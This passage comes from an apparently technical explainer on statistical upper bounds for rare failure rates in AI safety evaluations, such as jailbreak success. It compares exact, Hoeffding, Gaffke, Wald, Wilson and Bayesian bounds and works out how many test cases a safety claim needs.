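KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart the two rates are, which is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q. If p is so high that KL(q, p) exceeds ln(1/δ)/n, the tail probability must be below δ, so the exact method would exclude p too. The highest p that remains is therefore a valid upper bound. For 3 successes in 100, this bound is 9.1%.

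Finding it still takes a numerical search, so it saves no work over the exact bound. A formula that fits on one line needs a further simplification. The slope of KL(q, p) as p increases is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, the slope is at least 4(p − q), and adding it up from q to p gives KL(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)². Putting this into the Chernoff bound produces the Hoeffding bound:

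p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

One can also use the fact that p(1 − p) is less than p, which is a better approximation for small rates. That leads to another formula on Langford's list:

p ≤ k/n + √(2(k/n) · ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 · ln(1/δ)/n

For 100 cases and δ = 0.05, the four methods give these upper bounds:

| Method | 0 successes | 3 successes | 38 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.0% | 7.6% | 46.7% |
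| Relative-entropy Chernoff | 3.0% | 9.1% | 50.2% |
| Small-rate formula | 6.0% | 13.2% | 59.1% |
| Hoeffding | 12.2% | 15.2% | 50.2% |

The last column matches Langford's example of 38 errors in 100, for which the exact interval was 0.30 to 0.47 and the Hoeffding formula gives 0.26 to 0.50. The Hoeffding formula is a reasonable substitute at that error rate, but its bound is twice the exact bound at 3 successes and four times the exact bound at zero.

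This happens because the derivation replaced p(1 − p) with ¼. p(1 − p) is the variance of a single case, and it equals ¼ only when p is 50%. At a rate of 3% it is 0.029, less than an eighth of ¼. Hoeffding's formula always adds the margin suited to a 50% rate, which for 100 cases is 12.2 percentage points regardless of the number of successes.

When there are no successes, the exact bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n and Hoeffding's only in proportion to 1/√n, so Hoeffding's becomes looser relative to the exact bound as n grows. With no successes in 10,000 cases, the exact bound is 0.03% and Hoeffding's is 1.2%, about forty times as high. Langford is referring to this difference when he says the exact calculation can bring "functional (rather than merely constant)" improvements. The Chernoff bound is identical to the exact one in this case, because KL(0, p) is −ln(1 − p).

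The usual argument for the looser formulas is speed, but the exact bound is so fast that the saving hardly matters. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a language model answer a question only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the system computes an upper bound on the failure rate among accepted answers for successive candidate thresholds. It uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, and the paper suggests Hoeffding's inequality for large-scale use because it needs less computation. However, *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) reports that a Clopper–Pearson interval takes about 0.02 milliseconds in Python, far less time than a language model needs to generate a single answer.

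Hoeffding's bound does have one real advantage. It also holds for scores anywhere between 0 and 1, where the binomial distribution does not apply.

### Graded scores

Many evaluations use graded scores rather than pass or fail. A grader might give a response 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for partial help with a harmful task and 1 for full help. The evaluator then wants an upper bound on the mean score. Converting the scores to successes and failures with a cut-off discards information and bounds the share of responses that reach the cut-off instead of the mean score.

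In 2005 the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed a test that leads to a much better bound than Hoeffding's. Start with the n scores x₁, …, xₙ and add one imaginary score of 1, the worst possible. Then scatter n random points uniformly between 0 and 1. They cut the line into n + 1 pieces, whose lengths D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ add up to 1. Use these lengths as weights in an average:

T = D₀ · 1 + D₁ · x₁ + … + Dₙ · xₙ

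Scattering the points again gives new weights and a new value of T, while the scores stay fixed. The upper bound is the 1 − δ quantile of T.

For pass/fail data this is the exact bound. If k of the scores are 1 and the rest are 0, T is the total length of k + 1 pieces, one for each success and one for the imaginary score. The total length has the same distribution for any k + 1 pieces, so we can take the first k + 1. Their total length is the position of the (k + 1)th smallest random point, and the 1 − δ quantile of that position is the exact bound, as the beta formula showed.

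Suppose 94 of 100 responses score 0 and the other 6 score 0.5. The mean is 3%, the same as for 3 full successes in 100, but the scores vary less. Gaffke's 95% upper bound is 6.7%, compared with 7.6% for 3 full successes. Hoeffding's formula uses only the mean, so it gives 15.2% in both cases.

For two decades, nobody could prove that the bound had the coverage it appeared to have. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) derived the same bound another way and showed that it was never wider than several intervals with known guarantees, but left its coverage as a conjecture. Vlassis and Thomas proved Gaffke's conjecture in July 2026 in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any distribution of scores, as long as the scores are independent and lie between known limits.

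The simplest way to compute the bound is to simulate T many times and take the 95th percentile. Each simulation draws n + 1 exponential random numbers, divides each by their total to get the weights, and calculates T. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) avoids the random error of simulation by expressing the density of T as a B-spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, then integrating it and finding the quantile by bisection. Abraham offers a faster method for scores that take a few known values, in packages called `gaffke` for Python and R. The function `gaffke_ci(counts, values, alpha)` returns a two-sided interval, so a one-sided 95% upper bound is the upper end with `alpha` set to 0.10. The `values` argument must include 1 even if no response scored 1, because the program treats the highest listed score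 as the worst possible.

Abraham also compares two-sided 95% intervals for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. With 30 cases, the average width is 0.27 for Gaffke's interval and 0.47 for Hoeffding's. The best competitor that roughly keeps the guarantee is based on betting strategies and averages 0.32. Student's t interval, the textbook choice for a mean, averages 0.25, slightly narrower than Gaffke's. But for some distributions of scores, the t interval contains the true mean only 31% of the time, while Gaffke's contains it at least 95.4% of the time for every distribution in the comparison.

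Gaffke's interval leaves little room for improvement in large samples. Ming and colleagues prove that its width approaches that of the usual normal interval, which has no guarantee for any finite sample. Gaffke's interval also reaches the best possible limits when δ shrinks as the sample grows, whether slowly or exponentially. In small samples it is still conservative, even for continuous scores, which have no jumps between whole numbers. With 30 observations from each of seven continuous distributions, Gaffke's test at the 5% level wrongly rejected the true mean in only 1.6% to 2.8% of samples. Some slack is expected because the method has to work for every possible distribution.

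Ming and colleagues also show that Gaffke's interval can be improved. For any sample size of two or more, they construct another valid interval that always lies inside Gaffke's and is sometimes shorter, although the practical gain is small. This is compatible with Bissias and Learned-Miller's theorem that no valid bound can improve on Gaffke's if it ranks samples in the same order, because the shorter interval ranks some samples differently. It gains nothing with pass/fail data, because its upper bound still depends only on the count and never falls as the count rises, and no valid bound with these properties can be lower than the exact one.

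## When do normal approximations give a misleading bound?

Normal approximations replace the binomial distribution with the normal distribution, or bell curve. They work well when a test produces many successes and many failures, but a safety evaluation usually produces few successes or none. The normal approximation that most statistics courses teach often gives an upper bound that is too low. After 3 successes in 100 cases, its 95% upper bound is 5.8%, while the exact bound is 7.6%. After no successes, its bound is 0%, however many cases the evaluator ran. Hoeffding's and Chernoff's formulas, by contrast, give bounds that are too high.

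### The Wald and Wilson bounds

As before, q is the observed rate k/n. If the true rate is p, then q has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a normal curve as n grows. A normal variable falls more than z = 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. An evaluator can therefore reject every candidate rate that lies more than z standard deviations above q, and the highest remaining rate is the upper bound. This is the same inversion that produces the exact bound, with a normal tail in place of the binomial one.

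The standard deviation depends on p, which the evaluator doesn't know. The Wald bound substitutes the observed rate:

Wald bound = q + z · √(q(1 − q)/n)

For 3 successes in 100 trials, the normal approximation estimates the standard deviation of the success rate as 1.71 percentage points, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3% + 1.645 × 1.71% = 5.8%. With no successes, the estimated rate and standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero.

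The Wilson bound, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, uses the standard deviation that each candidate rate would imply. The bound is the higher of the two solutions of

(p − q)² = z² · p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic equation in p, so it has an explicit solution:

Wilson bound = [q + z²/(2n) + z · √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With no successes it reduces to z²/(n + z²), which is 2.63% for 100 cases.

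| Successes in 100 | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.63% | 2.95% |
| 1 | 2.64% | 4.36% | 4.66% |
| 2 | 4.30% | 5.86% | 6.16% |
| 3 | 5.81% | 7.27% | 7.57% |
| 38 | 46.0% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

At low counts, the Wald bound is about what Wilson's formula gives for one success fewer. Suppose the observed rate is 3% and the candidate for the true rate is 8%. Wilson's formula uses the standard deviation at the candidate rate, which is 2.7 points. The 5-point gap is then 1.8 standard deviations, and the normal curve gives a 3.3% probability of a result that low, close to the exact 3.7%. Wald's formula uses the standard deviation at the observed rate, which is only 1.7 points, so the same gap becomes 2.9 standard deviations and the probability falls to 0.2%. A count that is low by chance therefore lowers both the observed rate and the margin that Wald's formula adds to it.

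The 95% Wald upper bound can have coverage far below 95% when the true success rate is low. At a true rate of 1%, 37% of 100-case evaluations see no successes and report a bound of zero, so coverage is only 63%. Coverage rises to 93% at a true rate of 2.6%, then drops to 76% at 2.7%, because the bound after one success is now also too low. At a true rate of 50%, the bound falls below the true rate in only 4.4% of evaluations.

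The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An expansion in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* implies that the exact bound exceeds the Wald bound by roughly

[z²(1 − 2q) + 2 − q] / (3n)

At low observed rates, the gap between the exact and normal upper bounds is about 1.6/n at 95% confidence, equivalent to 1.6 successes. An error of that size hardly matters with 60 observed successes. At very low counts, the expansion behind this estimate is inaccurate and the true gap is wider, at 1.8/n for 3 successes and 3/n for none.

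### What tests of the Wald formula have found

Langford compared exact intervals with normal approximations on real classifiers. He trained a decision tree on part of each of 13 datasets from a public machine learning repository and counted its errors on the rest. For each tree, he calculated two intervals for the true error rate. One used the exact method with an error probability of 2.5% at each end, and the other extended two estimated standard deviations either side of the observed rate. Some of the two-sigma intervals included error rates below 0% or above 100%. When a tree made no errors on the held-out data, the two-sigma interval had zero width. The comparison can't measure coverage because the trees' true error rates are unknown, but a zero-width interval is clearly wrong because a finite test can't determine an error rate exactly.

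Coverage can be calculated without data by adding up binomial probabilities. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) did this for two-sided Wald intervals and found that coverage is erratic even in large samples. With 100 cases, a 95% interval covers a true rate of 10.6% with probability 95.2%, but a true rate of 10.7% with probability 91.1%. Coverage can also fall as the sample grows. At a true rate of 50%, it is 95.1% with 17 cases and 91.9% with 40.

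Their most relevant example for safety work has a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage rises slowly with the number of cases, reaches 94.5% at 591, and falls to 79.2% at 592. It falls because the upper end of the interval for a single success is just above 0.5% with 591 cases and just below it with 592. About 20% of evaluations of this size produce one success or none, and at 592 cases all of their intervals miss the true rate.

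Textbooks usually attach a warning to the Wald interval. Brown and colleagues collected these warnings from 11 popular texts, and the most common kind allows the formula when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10. Evaluators can't check this rule, because p is the rate they are trying to estimate. The rule is also too lenient. Even as the number of cases grows without limit, the Wald interval's coverage is only 87.0% at some rates with np of 5 or more, and 90.5% at some rates with np of 10 or more. The corresponding figures for Wilson's interval are 93.6% and 93.8%.

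These rules work less well for one-sided bounds than for two-sided intervals. With 100 cases and a true rate just above 5.8%, np is 5.8, and the Wald upper bound falls below the true rate in 16% of evaluations instead of 5%. At a true rate just above 11.2%, where np is more than 11, this still happens in 12% of evaluations. Some texts replace p with k/n, which makes the rule checkable. An evaluator with 3 successes would then at least know not to use the formula, though Brown and colleagues object that a condition on the data gives no information about coverage, which is defined before the data exist.

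Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula in conditions meant to resemble language model benchmarks, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem). In their simplest experiment, with independent questions, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations at each rate for each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and recorded how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95% at every size.

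The 92.5% figure understates the Wald formula's inaccuracy at low rates because it is an average over true rates from 0 to 100%, and only one draw in twenty is below 5%. Evaluations of rare failures mostly involve these low rates, where the formula is least accurate. A one-sided upper bound from 100 cases falls below the true rate 25% of the time, on average, when true rates are between 0 and 5%.

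### Miller's recommendation

Bowyer and colleagues were replying in part to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which urged developers to stop reporting benchmark scores as if they were exact. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions and recommends reporting the mean score with its standard error. A 95% interval is then the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for pass/fail questions is the two-sided Wald interval.

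Miller's reason is that the central limit theorem applies to any score with a finite variance, provided there are many questions. The same method therefore works for pass/fail results and fractional scores. It also extends to related groups of questions and to differences between models, for which the exact binomial method has no direct equivalent. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

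It is easy to overlook the condition that the formula needs many questions. Miller's worked examples use benchmarks of 164 to 9,622 questions, with invented scores between 63% and 92%. The formula is accurate enough in that range, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They object to using it on smaller ones, which are becoming common as tasks get harder to write and grade. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, Wald intervals for real models extended past 100% or had zero width. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the formula becomes safe, because the answer depends too much on context. They argue that better methods are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

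In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) fitted smooth distributions to the results of 19 models on each of 24 imaging tasks. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from each distribution and checked the coverage of commonly used confidence intervals. The number of cases needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the task, the metric and the averaging method.

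The number of cases in a safety evaluation is the wrong basis for judging whether a normal approximation is reliable. The Wald upper bound is still zero after ten thousand cases without a success.

### Is the exact interval too wide?

Few statisticians now defend the Wald interval for rare events. They disagree about what should replace it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson, which they call overly conservative in practice, and this is a common view among statisticians. Brown and colleagues went further in 2001 and called the exact interval "wastefully conservative", unsuitable for practical use unless someone insists on coverage of at least 95% at every rate. They recommended three alternatives:

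- Wilson's interval, for small samples.
- The Jeffreys interval, also for small samples. It is the Bayesian interval from the Jeffreys prior, which favours rates near 0 and 1.
- The Agresti–Coull interval, for more than 40 cases. It adds z²/2 imaginary successes and as many imaginary failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. For a two-sided 95% interval that is about two of each, which makes it easy to teach.

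The statisticians who commented on the paper disagreed about what a confidence level should guarantee. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta likened intervals that fall short of their stated level to a fortune teller with a record worse than advertised. To test whether exact intervals are wastefully wide, they compared the Jeffreys interval with two exact methods that are less conservative than Clopper–Pearson. With 25 cases, the Jeffreys interval was at most 2.5 percentage points shorter than either.

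Brown and colleagues replied that these intervals could be 8% to 10% longer than the Jeffreys and Wilson ones, which they did not consider negligible. Their main argument was that in modern statistics most models are only approximately true and most procedures have only approximate coverage, so readers already take "95%" to mean "close to 95%". They conceded that the binomial model is a somewhat special case, since in some applications one can trust it to very high precision.

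Almost all of this argument concerned two-sided intervals and rates anywhere from 0 to 1. Safety evaluators usually want a one-sided bound on a rate near zero, and the comparison gives a different result in that case.

### One-sided bounds near zero

With 100 cases, the Wilson upper bound after no successes is 2.63%. If the true rate is just above that, the bound misses (falls below the true rate) whenever the count is zero, which happens in 6.9% of evaluations. For true rates just above the bounds for one, two and three successes, the miss probability is 6.5%, 6.3% and 6.2%. Running more cases does not remove the problem at zero successes. With a large number of cases n, the bound is about 2.7/n, and the miss probability for true rates just above it approaches 6.7%.

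The table below compares the alternatives for one-sided 95% upper bounds. The fourth column gives the miss probability when the true rate is just above the method's bound for zero successes, and the last column gives the average miss probability for true rates between 0 and 5%.

| Method (100 cases) | 0 successes | 3 successes | Misses just above the zero-success bound | Average misses, rates 0–5% |
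|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 5.8% | nearly 100% | 25% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.90% | 6.9% | 14.7% | 4.0% |
| Cai | 2.01% | 6.9% | 13.1% | 3.5% |
| Wilson | 2.63% | 7.3% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Uniform prior | 2.92% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Exact | 2.95% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Agresti–Coull | 3.17% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 0.9% |

The Jeffreys bound has an average miss probability close to the intended 5%, but its miss probability reaches almost 15% at its worst point. Wilson's bound also has a miss probability above 5% at some success rates, yet on average it is nearly as conservative as the exact bound, so near zero it provides little of the reduction in conservatism expected from an approximate method.

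Wilson's formula behaves this way because the binomial distribution is skewed when p is small. Counts can't go below zero, so the lower tail is shorter than the normal curve's and the upper tail is longer. Brown and colleagues point out that a two-sided interval can hide this effect because the errors at its two ends offset each other. A one-sided bound has no such offset, so a formula's good two-sided performance is weak evidence that its one-sided bound is accurate.

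The Wilson interval's lower bound is much worse than its upper bound, which matters to anyone trying to show that a danger exists. After one success in 100 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound is 0.22%, more than four times the exact bound of 0.05%. If the true rate is just below 0.22%, the Wilson bound is too high whenever there is at least one success, which happens in 20% of 100-trial evaluations.

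*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* reports that T. Tony Cai, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, later studied one-sided bounds separately and found the Wald and Wilson versions very poor. He proposed a bound with extra terms that correct for the lopsidedness. Liu and Kott compared it with nine other methods for samples of 30 in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*. They plotted lower bounds, but a lower bound on a rate near 100% behaves like an upper bound on a rate near zero, because successes and failures trade places.

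At that end of the range, Liu and Kott found that Wilson's bound tends to cover too often, though less so than the exact one, and that the Jeffreys bound has deep drops in coverage. They preferred Cai's bound and a similar one of their own, whose coverage stays close to 95% at nearly every rate but falls as low as 88% for Cai's and 90.1% for theirs. Cai's bound has its lowest coverage just above the limit it gives for no successes, as it does with 100 cases. Of the ten bounds, the exact one was the only one whose coverage never fell below 95%. Liu and Kott call their results "coverage intervals" instead of confidence intervals because the intervals aim for approximate coverage.

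Some critics of the exact interval still use it at zero successes. Brown and colleagues noticed that the Jeffreys interval's coverage drops sharply when p is near 0 or 1, so they proposed a modified version. At zero successes, it replaces the Jeffreys upper limit with the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = δ/2, which is the two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit.

Wilson's upper bound can be higher than the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound when there are few successes. After no successes in 100 cases, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 3.70% by Wilson's method and 3.62% by the exact method. The gap is larger at one-sided 99% confidence, where Wilson's method gives 5.1% and the exact method 4.5% after no successes, and 10.0% and 9.7% after 3. Casella's suggested continuity correction, which treats k successes as k + ½ in Wilson's formula, gives one-sided 95% bounds of 3.5% and 7.9% for 0 and 3 successes,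 also above the exact ones. An evaluator who chose these methods to get narrower intervals would get higher upper bounds at the low counts that safety evaluations tend to produce.

### What the Bayesian alternative changes

Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian interval uses a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the test. Its one-sided upper bound equals the exact bound for k successes in n + 1 cases, as if the evaluator had run one more case and it had failed. With no successes in 100 cases, the extra failure lowers the bound only from 2.95% to 2.92%, so anyone who finds the exact upper bound too conservative near zero should find this one too conservative as well.

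The two-sided version has a flaw that the exact interval lacks. After no successes in 100 trials, cutting 2.5% from each end of the posterior distribution gives an interval from 0.025% to 3.6%, which excludes a rate of zero. If the true rate is 0.01%, about 99% of evaluations see no successes, and all of their intervals lie entirely above the true rate. An evaluator who uses Bowyer and colleagues' code for a test with no harmful outputs should set the lower limit to zero.

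The Jeffreys prior lowers the upper bound much further because it gives more weight to rates near zero before any data are seen. Brown and colleagues also defended the Jeffreys interval without using a prior, as a smoothed form of the mid-P interval, which counts half the probability of the observed result. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* found an error in their derivation, which treats the inverse of a sum of two functions as the sum of their inverses. The two intervals still give similar one-sided upper bounds at 3 successes (6.9% for Jeffreys and 7.0% for mid-P), but the bounds differ more at zero successes (1.9% and 2.3%).

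### Average coverage or guaranteed coverage

The choice of method depends mostly on whether the evaluator needs at least 95% coverage at every possible true rate, or only 95% coverage on average over a range of rates, usually from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The first requirement is the traditional definition, which Agresti and Min (2001) state in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, and the exact bound meets it.

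Average coverage makes sense for someone who reports results for many systems. True rates vary widely across a leaderboard of 50 models and 20 benchmarks, so readers lose nothing if some intervals cover the true rate 93% of the time and others 97%, and they benefit from the shorter intervals. The argument is weaker when the true rates cluster near zero, because an average over the whole range then mostly reflects rates that the evaluator never sees.

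For a decision about one model, it is useful to have a 95% upper bound that holds at least 95% of the time whatever the true success rate is. Suppose a policy allows deployment if the 95% upper bound on a jailbreak's success rate is below 2%, and the evaluator runs 100 cases. With the Jeffreys bound, a model passes only if the jailbreak fails in every case. A model whose true rate is 2.1%, above the limit, passes in 12% of evaluations. With the exact bound, no model can pass on 100 cases, because the bound is 2.95% even when there are no successes.

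An approximate method tends to perform near its worst, rather than its average, when someone has designed the test around it. A developer who wants to run as few cases as possible will choose the smallest number at which a result with no successes meets the limit, and coverage drops most at exactly that point. For a limit of 3%, a developer using the Jeffreys bound needs 63 cases without a success, and a model with a true rate of 3% would produce that result 14.7% of the time. With Wilson's bound, the developer needs 88 cases, and the chance is 6.9%.

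One could repair an approximate interval by raising its nominal confidence until its real coverage never drops below 95%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* examined this for the two-sided Jeffreys interval. With 1,000 to 1,500 cases, the nominal error probability has to fall from 5% to about 4%. To reach an expected width of 4 percentage points at a true rate of 50%, the repaired interval needs 186 more cases than the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. The paper concludes that the exact interval is generally better than approximate ones adjusted in this way.

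Brown and colleagues' point about imperfect models is still partly valid. If the test cases resemble one another, the true coverage of every method in the table may be far below 95%, and the difference between Wilson's bound and the exact one becomes trivial. But that is a reason to fix the sampling, not a reason to use a formula that would miss the true rate too often even with perfect sampling.

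### Where a normal approximation is good enough

Normal approximations work when there are many successes and many failures. After 60 successes in 2,000 cases, the one-sided 95% upper bounds are 3.63% by Wald, 3.69% by Wilson and 3.71% by the exact method, a difference that would change few decisions. With 10,000 cases and a true rate of 1%, which gives 100 successes on average, the Wald bound falls below the true rate in about 5.7% of evaluations and the other two do so in 4.6%. Even here there is little reason to choose Wald. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) showed in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are shorter on average than the Wald interval unless the true rate is near 0 or 1.

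Miller's approach works best for comparisons between models. If two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends computing the standard error of the question-by-question differences in their scores. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation cancels. In one of Miller's invented examples, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics questions, and the interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. On 164 coding questions, the second model leads by 3.1 points, but the interval runs from 1.0 point in the first model's favour to 7.2 in the second's, so the lead could be noise. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that implements these methods, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

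The normal approximation also fails for comparisons between models when the event is rare, because only the prompts on which the models differ carry any information. Suppose one model gives 3 harmful answers to 100 prompts and another gives none to the same 100 prompts. The normal calculation on the paired differences gives a two-sided p-value of 8%, while the exact sign test, which treats each of the three disagreements as a coin toss, gives 25%. Bowyer and colleagues found that non-Bayesian paired intervals fell well short of their stated coverage in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers.

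| What the evaluator wants | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| An upper bound on a rare event, including after no successes | Exact |
| A pass/fail decision against a fixed limit | Exact |
| A lower bound to show that a rare harm occurs | Exact |
| Intervals for many mid-range scores, with tens or hundreds of cases each | Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior |
| An interval from at least 100 successes and 100 failures | Any of them, including Wald |
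| The difference between two models that often disagree, on hundreds of shared questions | Normal interval on the paired differences |
| The difference between two models that rarely disagree | Exact sign test, or a paired Bayesian interval |

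## How many test cases does a safety claim need?

To claim with 95% confidence that an attack works at most 1% of the time, an evaluator needs at least 299 independent test cases, and 299 is enough only if the attack fails in every one. The evaluator gets this number by choosing the 1% limit first, then finding the smallest number of test cases for which the exact upper bound could be that low.

### The smallest test that can support a claim

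Let p₀ be the limit and c the largest number of successes the evaluator will accept. The claim p ≤ p₀ is justified if U(c) is at most p₀. Because the lower tail falls as the rate rises, this is the same condition as

F(c, p₀) ≤ δ

In other words, a model whose true rate is exactly p₀ must have at most a probability δ of producing c or fewer successes. With c = 0 the tail is (1 − p₀)^n, so n must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − p₀). For a limit of 1% that is 298.07, which rounds up to 299. Rounding matters here, because 298 clean cases give a bound of 1.0002%. For larger c, a program can raise n until the condition holds:

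```python
from scipy.stats import binom

def cases_needed(limit, allowed=0, delta=0.05):
    n = allowed + 1
    while binom.cdf(allowed, n, limit) > delta:
        n += 1
    return n
```

The table gives the results at 95% confidence:

| Limit claimed | 0 successes allowed | 1 allowed | 2 allowed | 3 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
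| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 77,535 |

A limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases. At a 1% limit and 95% confidence, allowing one success adds 174 cases, a second adds 155 and a third adds 145. With no successes allowed, moving from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of cases by about half, to 459 for a 1% limit, 4,603 for 0.1% and 46,050 for 0.01%.

### The chance of failing a safe model

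The plans in each row give the same protection against passing a model above the limit, but they differ in how often they fail a model well below it. Under the 299-case plan, a model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, passes only if none of the 299 cases is a success. The probability of that is 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%, so the plan would fail such a model in about one evaluation in four.

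| True rate | 299 cases, 0 allowed | 473 cases, 1 allowed | 628 cases, 2 allowed | 773 cases, 3 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

To pass the 299-case plan 95% of the time, a model needs a true rate below about 0.017%, or 1/58 of the limit. Under the plan that allows three successes, a rate of about 0.18% is low enough. A model whose true rate is half the limit needs a much larger plan, with about 2,550 cases and up to 17 successes allowed, to pass 90% of the time.

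Lee (2026) ran into this problem in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, which presents a system where a language model reads each change in a long stream of events and a separate program tracks the resulting state. A window of about 43,700 changes counted as a failure if it contained at least one reading error. The first run had no failures in 299 windows, which gave an upper bound of 0.997%, just inside the 1% target. A second run of 299 windows on a fresh machine had one failure, and the bound rose to 1.58%. Lee then planned a separate run of 473 windows with one failure allowed, saw one, and met the target with a bound of 0.999%.

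The second run is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the new machine. If the true failure rate were 0.2% on both machines, a 299-window run would miss the target 45% of the time. The 473-window run cost 63 US cents, so there was little reason to start with a plan that allowed no failures.

The evaluator has to choose c before the test. If they plan to allow no successes but decide to allow one after seeing it, they are using a different rule, with a higher error probability.

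### Planning for precision

Some evaluators want to estimate a rate instead of checking it against a limit. The textbook approach is to choose a margin of error in percentage points and solve the Wald formula for n, but this works badly for rare events. For a true rate of 1% and a margin of 4 points, the formula gives a sample size of only 24 cases. About 79% of such samples contain no successes and produce a zero-width interval that misses the true rate, so coverage is only 21%.

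McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, propose setting the margin as a fraction of the rate itself. If r is that fraction and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval, the Wald formula becomes

n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p)

Multiplying both sides by p gives an expected number of successes of about z²/r², however rare the event is. A margin of 40% of the rate requires about 24 expected successes, and a margin of 10% requires about 384. McGrath and Burke recommend margins between 10% and 50%.

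For a 40% margin and a true rate of 0.1%, they calculate that the Wald interval needs about 24,000 cases, Wilson's 25,000, Agresti–Coull's 26,000 and the exact interval 34,000. Most of the exact interval's extra 10,000 or so cases over Wald seem to come from how they measured the margin, though they attribute them to the method's conservatism. With 34,000 cases and 34 successes, the exact interval's upper end is 40% above the observed rate. Their Wilson figure instead fits a margin defined as half the interval's width. By that definition, the exact method needs about 27,000 cases, only an eighth more than Wald.

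McGrath and Burke find that all four methods have similar coverage when the sample is planned this way. This is unsurprising, because a plan with at least 15 expected successes avoids the low counts at which the methods disagree. However, they compare two-sided intervals. With 24,000 cases and a true rate of 0.1%, the one-sided 95% Wald upper bound still falls below the true rate in about 9% of evaluations, rather than the intended 5%.

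To plan for precision, the evaluator must also guess the rate before the test. If the true rate is a tenth of the guess, a test sized to produce 24 successes will produce about two or three. An acceptance plan requires only the limit, which the evaluator chooses.

### Weighing a clean benchmark

A test that is too small to support a confidence claim can still be evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Take a high harm rate a and a lower one b. A clean run of n prompts is

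[(1 − b)/(1 − a)]^n

times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher. By Bayes' theorem, the evaluator should multiply their earlier odds in favour of the lower rate by this factor.

Kaur's main example is a clean run on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The example compares two possible rates, one half the other, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The clean run multiplies the odds in favor of 0.5% over 1% by 13.7. The factor is only 1.3 for 0.05% over 0.1%, and 1.03 for 0.005% over 0.01%, which is practically no evidence.

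These factors depend heavily on the choice of the lower rate. With the higher rate fixed at 1%, the same 520 clean prompts give:

| Lower rate compared with 1% | Factor in favour of the lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 13.7 |
| 0.1% | 111 |
| 0% | 186 |

An evaluator who reports only "a factor of 111" therefore leaves out half of the information. The last row is directly linked to confidence bounds. If the alternative is that the harm never happens, the factor is 1/(1 − a)^n. For a rate of a = 1%, it first reaches 20 at 299 prompts, the same number as in the acceptance plan.

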